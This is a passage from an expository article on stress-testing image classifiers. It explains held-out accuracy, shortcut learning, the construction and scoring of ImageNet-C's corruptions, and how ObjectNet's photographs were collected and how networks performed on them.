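# Stress-testing image classifiers with ImageNet-C and ObjectNet

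## What held-out accuracy measures, and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, using a fixed list of classes. Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. To find out how good a classifier is, developers usually set aside part of the collection before training and test the finished model on those photographs. The share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

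ImageNet-C and ObjectNet are two test collections from 2019 whose makers thought held-out accuracy left too much unchecked. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by distorting existing photographs with noise, blur, artificial weather and similar effects. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph household objects at home, in assigned rooms and often in odd poses. Both collections are stress tests, meaning that each tests a requirement that held-out accuracy does not check.

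### ImageNet and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most research uses a subset prepared for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They chose 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. They searched Flickr and other search engines for each class under its various names, in several languages, and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture showed the right thing. Since 2012 the subset has held 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers have not released the test labels, so researchers commonly report accuracy on the validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale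 Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, did so for most of its experiments.

A classifier ranks all 1,000 classes for every image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is ranked in the top five. The organisers included the top-5 measure because each image has only one label but may show several objects. A picture of a strawberry beside an apple may be labelled "strawberry", for example, and the image doesn't indicate which fruit was labelled. The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

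Progress by this measure was very fast. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (the network AlexNet), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

### What the number estimates

In the standard procedure, a developer shuffles a collection of images and splits it at random into a training set and a held-out set. ImageNet's organisers instead took the training images from their existing collection, gathered new images for validation and testing, and split only the new images at random. Because they used the same search strategy and voting scheme throughout, all three sets still contain the same sort of photograph.

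Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the source, meaning the process that produces pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$, and $f$ for the classifier. Held-out accuracy on $n$ images is then an estimate of

$$P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big),$$

the probability that the classifier is right about a fresh image from $\mathcal{D}$. It is a good estimate. For a model with a true top-1 accuracy of 76%, a sample of 50,000 images will usually land within about 0.4 percentage points of the truth. But the precision concerns $\mathcal{D}$ alone. Nothing in the calculation bears on photographs from a different source, and collecting another 50,000 images in the same way would only shrink an error that is already small.

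Held-out testing catches an important failure called overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images without learning anything general and does badly on images it has not seen. It cannot catch a rule that works throughout the collection for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts, which perform well on data from the training source but fail on data that differ systematically from it. If a cue goes with the label in the training images, a random split guarantees that it also does so in the held-out images, apart from sampling noise, so the test does not penalise a model for relying on the cue.

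For example, suppose a collection holds 5,000 photographs of boats and 5,000 of cars. 95% of the boats are on water, and the rest are on trailers or in driveways with no water in view. 95% of the cars have only dry land behind them, and the rest are parked beside water. A random fifth of the collection, held out for testing, contains about 1,000 boats and 1,000 cars in the same proportions. A classifier that labels an image "boat" whenever it shows water and "car" otherwise gets about 950 of each right, or 95%. A classifier that uses the object's shape and is right 93% of the time, whatever the background, has lower held-out accuracy.

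Then both classifiers go to work on photographs from somewhere else.

| Source of the test images | Background typical of the class | Water rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original collection | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Photographs with backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| A boatyard and a ferry terminal | 30% | 30% | 93% |

The water rule is right exactly as often as the background is typical. Its accuracy therefore falls to 50% when backgrounds carry no information, and lower still when most boats are ashore and most cars are by the water. If the shape rule had also scored 95% on the held-out images, validation accuracy would have given no reason to prefer either rule, a condition known as underspecification.

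Real networks mix many cues and seldom follow a rule this crude, but they do take similar shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by position. A network that processes every part of the image alike could not have taken that particular shortcut. They also describe a less artificial case, a pneumonia detector that worked on X-ray scans from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with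 how common pneumonia was there. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that models could classify images from ImageNet-9, a test set based on ImageNet, by background alone, and made errors when the background came from a different class.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of images used to train a model and those used to test it. Images from the training source are in-distribution, and images from a different source are out-of-distribution. The joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, so a shift can change either factor. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, which means that the mix of images changes but any given image keeps its correct label.

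The boats and cars are a case of covariate shift, because the relation between the whole image and the label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. A boat on a trailer is a boat in either collection, and the boatyard only supplies more such pictures. The trouble comes from relying on water, which is only part of $X$. The probability that a picture with water in it shows a boat is 95% in the original collection but 30% at the boatyard and ferry terminal. Snow drifting across a photograph of a dog is also a covariate shift. But if two teams of annotators disagree about what counts as a "lawn" and what counts as "grass", $P(Y\mid X)$ itself has changed, and a drop in accuracy may then reflect the labels more than the model.

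Robustness to distortion also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A corruption, in the sense used for ImageNet-C, is an algorithmic distortion such as noise, blur or fog that leaves the correct label unchanged and does not depend on the classifier being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$, where $C$ is a set of corruptions, such as those caused by bad weather or cheap cameras, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ computed to fool a particular classifier. Adversarial robustness is the minimum accuracy under such changes, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $b$ is a small limit on the size of the change. (In practice the attacker usually picks a new $\delta$ for each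 image.) A model can do well on corruptions and very badly on adversarial perturbations, and ImageNet-C measures only corruption robustness.

### The evidence before 2019

The worry predates deep learning. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If each collection had been a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should have done little better than guessing, but it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, because side views were overrepresented in one collection and racing cars in ImageNet.

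Their second experiment bears more directly on held-out scores. They trained classifiers to recognize images containing a car or a person on each of six collections, and tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain the object above those that do not. For "car", the mean was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and averaged 34.4 on the other collections. These figures are rough, since each test used only 50 positive images and the collections differ in difficulty. For "person", classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on average on the other collections, helped by two very easy test sets. The methods also predate modern neural networks. Still, a classifier's score on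 one collection was a poor guide to its score on another, even though most of the collections came from the internet and were meant to represent the same world.

Newer networks can still tell which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are larger. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three huge web collections and reached 84.7% accuracy, where random guessing gives 33.3%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that much of this accuracy comes from traces left by resizing images of different original sizes. When they gave three such classifiers meaningless textures at a size typical of one collection, the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of every 1,000 to that collection. Grouping the real images by content, without dataset labels, matched the true source only 46.95% of the time. The objection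 is a good reason not to read the 84.7% as a difference in subject matter, although a simple classifier trained on the same content features still reached 66.91%. It is less reassuring about held-out accuracy, because a resizing trace that correlated with a class label would serve as a shortcut just as well as water does.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera traps to test a classifier in new places while keeping its task the same. Camera traps are fixed, automatically triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife, so each one repeatedly photographs the same patch of ground. The team trained a network on pictures from ten traps in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken by the same traps on different days and by nine other traps in the region. Top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.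 The mix of species was similar overall, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so scenery accounts for part of the difficulty. The error still more than doubled at the new locations, where the lighting, camera type and any background left inside the crop also differed.

Comparing networks with people can show whether a distorted image still contains enough information to be recognised. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and showed them photographs of ten dog breeds under five strengths of blur or random noise, starting with the strongest and reducing it until the person answered correctly. They tested three standard networks on the same sequence. People (92.9% correct) and networks were about equally accurate on clean images.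 Under blur and noise, people were well ahead, and they stayed ahead after the networks had extra training on distorted images. The dogs were therefore still recognisable, and the networks were failing to use the information that remained. However, the study was small and the extra training used only 250 images, so it was a weak test of how much training on distortions could help.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three standard networks on images distorted in twelve ways. In a laboratory, observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, giving 82,880 responses in total. Across the twelve distortions, people matched or beat the networks, with the largest gaps on noise, blur, rotation and warping. The researchers then trained networks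 from scratch on distorted images, one distortion per network. Each network beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on.

The gain did not carry over to other distortions. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of image helped only a little. Networks that had learned eight kinds, with one of the two noises left out, reached only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where chance is about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. (The team had only informal human comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise.) A developer who tested on held-out images with the same noise as the training set would have reported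 better-than-human robustness to noise. The distortions in a robustness test therefore have to stay out of the training data, since a model trained on them could score highly and still fail on the next one.

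## ImageNet-C: how the corruptions are made and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on distortions that were not in their training data. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each one at five severities to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The 75 combinations produce 3.75 million distorted images, each with the label of its original. The benchmark has no training set, so researchers run an already trained network on the distorted images and count its errors.

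### Making the corruptions

The 15 types belong to four families. The noise family has Gaussian noise, which occurs in dim light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete photons; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause. The blur family has defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The weather family has snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital family has contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

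Most of the programs are short. The software package YAMLE includes adapted copies, with the following settings for full-size images, where colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | What the program does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to every colour value | Standard deviation 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Sets random colour values to 0 or 1 | 3% of values | 27% |
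| Defocus blur | Spreads each pixel over a disc | Radius 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Zoom blur | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself | Up to 10% larger | Up to 30% |
| Brightness | Raises the brightness of every pixel | By 0.1 | By 0.5 |
| Contrast | Pulls every pixel towards the picture's mean colour | Keeps 40% of the difference | Keeps 5% |
| Pixelation | Shrinks the picture, then enlarges it again | To 60% of its width | To 25% |
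| JPEG compression | Saves the picture at low quality | Quality 25 | Quality 7 |

Fog takes more steps. The program first draws a random cloud by a method called the diamond-square algorithm. Starting from a coarse grid of points, it sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller offsets until every pixel has a fog value $h$ between 0 and 1. A picture $x$ whose brightest value is 1 then becomes

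$$\frac{x+kh}{1+k},$$

where $k$ rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. The original photograph therefore supplies 40% of the mixture at the lowest severity and 25% at the highest. Each picture gets its own cloud, because real fog varies even at a fixed thickness. The frost program blends in a random piece of a picture of frost, and the snow program draws random specks, smears them into streaks and whitens the photograph underneath.

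Smaller editions such as CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to images of 32 by 32 pixels, are quick to run but a poor substitute for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their paper, that results on images that small do not predict robustness on larger ones.

### The rule against training on them

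The early version of the paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions, to keep them new to the network. The 2019 version only discourages the practice and tells researchers to state clearly whether they have done it. Researchers may add other training images, crop and mirror their pictures as usual, and train on distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise.

The line is hard to draw in practice. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise both add an independent random amount to every pixel, and differ only in how those amounts are distributed. Training a network on uniform noise follows the rule, but Gaussian noise is then hardly new to it.

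Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four further types of distortion, one per family, for developers to use when choosing settings: speckle noise (stronger where the picture is brighter), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. These four do not count towards the score.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Corruption error adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total on the same pictures:

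$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The division adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet's average error was 81.9% on fog and only 56.5% on brightness, so the same error rate is a worse result on brightness than on fog. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. It is usually written as a percentage but is not an error rate. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network scores above 100.

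A low mCE can come from resisting corruption or simply from being a better classifier to begin with. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images, $E_{\text{clean}}$, before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

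The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80%, averaged over the severities, and a newer network's from 24% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is $62/80$, or 77.5%. Its relative corruption error is $38/36.5$, or 104%, because its error rose by 38 points and AlexNet's by 36.5. The newer network is better on the corrupted pictures, but by a similar margin to its lead on the clean ones.

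### The 2019 results

The invented case is close to the actual results. The table gives the published scores for several networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet images. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with a design introduced in 2015. ResNeXt is a variant that splits each block of layers into parallel branches. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

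| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed. AlexNet's error on each corruption is also published, so multiplying a model's score on each corruption by that error recovers its plain error rate. Averaged over the 15 types, AlexNet was wrong on about 79% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 on about 61%. AlexNet's error was about 35 points higher than on clean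 images, and ResNet-50's was about 37 points higher.

That 2019 conclusion holds only if the damage is measured in percentage points. AlexNet was right on only 56.5% of clean images, so it had less accuracy to lose. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) instead divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure AlexNet kept about 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, a clear gain. The difference in percentage points, which had not improved, is the right measure for someone who wants to know how many extra mistakes bad weather will cause. The ratio measures how much of what a network could recognise it can still recognise after the damage.

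ResNet-50's relative corruption error also varied widely around its average of 105.0. It was better than AlexNet's on brightness (62) and fog (79), but worse on JPEG compression (132) and elastic stretching (146).

The later designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50's error rate on clean images was only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2 and its relative mCE 88.6. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and still had the lower mCE. The larger network in each pair in the table also did better, while two small networks built for efficiency did worse than ResNet-50 (80.8 and 84.6). These differences would have been hard to predict from held-out accuracy, and Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better guide to future progress.

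Small gaps in mCE deserve some caution, though. The benchmark's project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, lists the standard ResNet-50 at 76.7 and another team's ResNet-50 at 80.6. Two networks of the same design can therefore differ by nearly four points, about half of ResNeXt-50's 8.5-point lead.

Testing many corruptions at once also revealed harm that a test on noisy images alone could have missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each picture through a standard noise-removal program before giving it to ResNet-50. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. A different treatment, which evens out local contrast, lowered the mCE to 74.5 after a little further training.

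### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network keeps giving the same answer while a picture changes very slightly. Each validation image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it tilts, brightens or grows. There are ten kinds of change. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, with $x_{i,j}$ as frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability for a change $p$ is

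$$\text{FP}(f,p)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\big[f(x_{i,j+1})\neq f(x_{i,j})\big]\right),$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. It is the share of steps at which the top answer changes. (Noise does not build up from frame to frame, so for noise the comparison is with the clean first frame.) ResNet-18 changed its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was scaled, which comes to four or five changes over 30 frames.

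The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a network that gave every image the same label would score perfectly. The mean flip rate divides a network's flip probability by AlexNet's for each of the ten changes, then averages the results. Stability and accuracy under corruption can rank networks differently: VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 versus 72.8), although ResNet-18 had the better mCE. ResNet-50 reached 58.0. On this measure, unlike on relative mCE, networks had improved a good deal since AlexNet.

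### Equal weights and the AlexNet divisor

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness accounts for how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the mCE gives all 15 types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in daylight. ResNet-50 was wrong on about 32% of the brightened images and 71% of those with Gaussian noise, so its error rate on images from a camera that mostly produces one of these corruptions would be far from the 61% average. The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but slightly lower corruption errors on fog (75 against 78) and brightness (68 against 69).

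Equal weights also favour whatever the benchmark contains several versions of. Laugros and colleagues measured this by training one network, $m_1$, partly on images with corruption $c_1$, another, $m_2$, partly on images with $c_2$, and a standard one on clean images only. With $R_c^m$ for the accuracy ratio described above, their overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

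Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested corruption. The score is 1 when the two corruptions are identical and 0 when training on either one doesn't help with the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the three noises overlapped heavily. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly.

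Laugros and colleagues then split the benchmark into the eight corruption types that overlapped most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. Four networks trained for robustness beat a standard ResNet-50 by 10 to 22 points of corruption error on the first group, but by only 5 to 10 on the second. The standard network had more room to improve on the first group, so overlap may not fully explain the difference. Still, a method that mainly improves how a network handles fine texture can lower more than half of the terms in the average.

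Two additional corruptions did not overlap with any of the 15. One covers the image's edges with a plain border, and the other covers a random square. Three of the four robust networks did 3 to 9 points worse on these than the standard ResNet-50. A low mCE is therefore not evidence that a network can classify partly covered objects.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruption types, though less visibly. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, so cutting a network's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by about 1.1 points on impulse noise and 1.8 on brightness. Relative mCE divides by AlexNet's rise in error from clean to corrupted images, which was 48.8 points on impulse noise and 13.0 on brightness. There, the same cut lowers the score by about 2 points on impulse noise and nearly 8 on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich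 remark that any baseline would do. Any baseline would put the corruption types on a common scale, but a different one would change these weights and could change the order of two networks with close scores.

Some researchers report an "mCE" without dividing by AlexNet's errors. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports mCE with this division for the full ImageNet-C and without it for a 100-class version. ResNet-50 would score 76.7 on the full benchmark with the division and about 61 without it, so two mCE scores are comparable only if both use the same formula.

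### What a severity level means

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the five severity levels as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". To match new corruptions to the ImageNet-C scale, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio near 25 decibels at severity 1 and 12 to 14 at severity 5. The ratio is lower when the pixels differ more from the original. These targets correspond to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the full brightness range at severity 1 and 20 to 25% at severity 5.

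Severity levels are not on a common scale across corruption types. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, assessed ImageNet-C-style corruptions with three standard image-quality measures. They found that the steps between levels were uneven, and that for some types the measured damage did not rise steadily with severity. Severity 3 of one type can thus be a much stronger distortion than severity 3 of another. For elastic stretching, in the settings that YAMLE copies, the first two levels mainly skew the whole picture, while the last three ripple it at the scale of a few pixels. A graph of error against severity for this type therefore mixes two different distortions.

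Some distortions can also hide the object itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does, and at severity 5 the contrast program keeps only 5% of each pixel's difference from the mean colour. If nobody could make out the object any longer, the label would be true only of the original photograph, yet the mCE would count a wrong answer there like any other. Hendrycks and Dietterich called current networks "decidedly subhuman" but reported no human scores on ImageNet-C, so the 2019 results do not show how much of a network's error at severity 5 a person would avoid. (Mistakes in ImageNet's own labels also carry over to every distorted copy.)

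### The effect of storing the images as JPEGs

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the distorted pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each picture in the Gaussian noise folder has been corrupted first by noise and then by mild compression. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked whether this mattered. They tested two copies of the InceptionV3 network, one with ordinary training and one also trained on Gaussian noise. Each was tested on the released files and on pictures corrupted in memory and never saved.

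At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the pictures in memory and 10% of the released files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary network, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary network, released files | Noise-trained, released files |
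|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

On the three noises, compression lowered the ordinary network's score by 3 to 4 points and the noise-trained network's by 27 to 29, which shrank the noise-trained network's lead from about 28 points to between 3 and 5. On fog, the noise-trained network was 6 points behind in memory but level on the files, so a researcher with only the files would not have noticed that noise training had made performance on fog worse. Ford and colleagues could not run motion blur, snow or frost in memory because of software problems, so their overall averages for the two versions cover different corruptions and should not be compared.

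The released files apply noise and then JPEG compression, which is realistic because many cameras save pictures as JPEGs after noise has entered at the sensor. A network that loses 47 points to compression that people barely notice has a real weakness. But the result is a poor measure of how the network handles noise alone, and the category's name doesn't indicate this.

The project page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends using the files rather than corrupting images in memory, so that everyone tests on identical pictures. Researchers who generate their own copies can introduce further differences. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a version that each user rebuilds from the original ImageNet images with the randomness fixed. A later release corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the way the files were encoded, so even two sets of TensorFlow results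 may come from different pictures.

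## ObjectNet: photographs with controlled pose, viewpoint and background

ImageNet-C's fog program does not change an object's pose or surroundings, so the benchmark cannot show whether a network that recognises a chair standing upright in a dining room would also recognise it lying on its side in a bathroom. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to test this. They had people take photographs at home and randomly assigned the pose, camera angle and room for each one.

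The random draw works like an experimental control, as random backgrounds did for the boats and cars. If a plate is as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a kitchen, associating plates with kitchens doesn't help a network recognize them.

### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms), private, alive or confusing (workers could not agree on what an armband is). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people own them. The remaining 313 classes include 113 that also appear in ImageNet.

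The photographers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each photograph took about a minute and a half:

1. The worker scanned a code that moved the task to a phone, then chose one object from a list of ten or asked for ten others. The software offered scarce classes more often, which kept the class sizes fairly even.
2. A description of one to four words named the object. Workers saw no example picture, because an example would have steered them towards objects that looked like it.
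3. A rectangular prism appeared on the screen, with labels on the faces that mattered for that object, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the prism from an ordinary pose into the required one, and a second animation showed where to hold the camera.
4. The worker took the object to the assigned room, posed it and lined it up with the prism, which stayed on the screen over the camera's view.
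5. The worker confirmed that the picture showed the right object and was not too blurry.

ObjectNet uses 50 rotations, three viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom). That makes 600 combinations, but a class has only about 160 photographs on average, so most combinations never occur in a given class.

In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The team checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. Of those submitted, 23% showed a screen, usually because the worker did not own the object and had photographed an image of it. Another 20% came from workplaces that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, and would have repeated the same few backgrounds. A further 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. Some pictures had more than one fault. The checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke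 the rules, since a stricter standard would have removed objects that are just hard to recognise.

ObjectNet's controls are looser than its design suggests. Workers could match a required rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are harder to turn than others, so pose still varies with class. Nobody told workers where in the room to stand or how much clutter to allow. A reviewer of the paper by Barbu and colleagues objected that the method adds its own biases, because a worker may have to hold an object in an unnatural position to match the rotation. The dataset is also limited to indoor objects that one person can lift.

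### The licence and the red border

ObjectNet has no training images. Its licence lets anyone use the photographs, even commercially, but not to tune the parameters of any model. Barbu and colleagues wanted a firm rule, unlike ImageNet-C's, because a network trained on a collection of images can quickly learn the shortcuts in it.

The licence also requires anyone who posts an ObjectNet picture online to keep the thin red border around it. Developers gather so many training images from the web that they can include test images without noticing. The border marks a picture as part of a test set, and a reverse image search can identify which one. Testers have to remove the border before they run a network. The Hugging Face copy of Barbu and colleagues' dataset carries a warning that the border is two pixels wide, although the original description gives one. A script that trims only one pixel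 would leave a red line around every image.

The rule about parameters does not cover choosing between finished models. A team could test a hundred networks on ObjectNet and keep the best without breaking the licence, but its final score would be somewhat too high. Barbu and colleagues suggested collecting the dataset again at regular intervals, which their software would make practical.

### The drop from ImageNet

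Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. MIT CSAIL's own article, *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models*, reports that accuracy fell from a high of 97% to between 50 and 55%, which are probably top-5 figures. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of shrinking.

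Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly classified 60 to 80% of the pictures of plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5% of those of French presses, pitchers and plates.

ImageNet and ObjectNet differ in much more than pose, viewpoint and room. ImageNet's pictures come largely from Flickr, where people post photographs they want others to see. Workers took ObjectNet's on their phones, often in poor indoor light, using whatever objects they happened to own. Many workers lived outside the United States, according to MIT CSAIL, so some of the ripe oranges are green and the bananas are unfamiliar sizes.

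The labels in ImageNet and ObjectNet also do not match exactly. A network trained on ImageNet assigns each image one of 1,000 classes, so a tester needs a list that converts these into ObjectNet's classes. Several ImageNet classes can correspond to one ObjectNet class, and the match is sometimes poor. For example, ImageNet has classes for folding chairs and rocking chairs but none for chairs in general, so an ordinary kitchen chair has no exact match. A network may misclassify that chair because of the labels rather than the pose.

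### Whether the three controls explain the drop

Comparisons within ObjectNet avoid most of these problems, because the pictures in every group come from the same kind of phone, home and label list. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy. They averaged the accuracy for the best rooms across the 113 classes, then for the second-best rooms, and so on, and did the same for rotation and viewpoint. The gap from best to worst was about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They argued that the averages would have been nearly equal if these settings did not affect networks' accuracy.

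Ranking the rooms separately for each class can reveal effects that a simple average by room would hide. For example, a plate may be easiest to recognise in a kitchen and a pillow in a bedroom. But the ranking also produces a gap between rooms when the room makes no difference, because with a limited number of pictures, some room will come out ahead by chance and be ranked first. Averaging over 113 classes does not remove this gap, because chance favours the top-ranked room in every class.

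An illustrative calculation gives the likely size of the effect. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or roughly 40 per room, and ResNet-152's overall accuracy was 29%. If all four rooms were equally easy, the accuracy measured in any one of them would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times 0.71}{40}}\approx 0.072,$$

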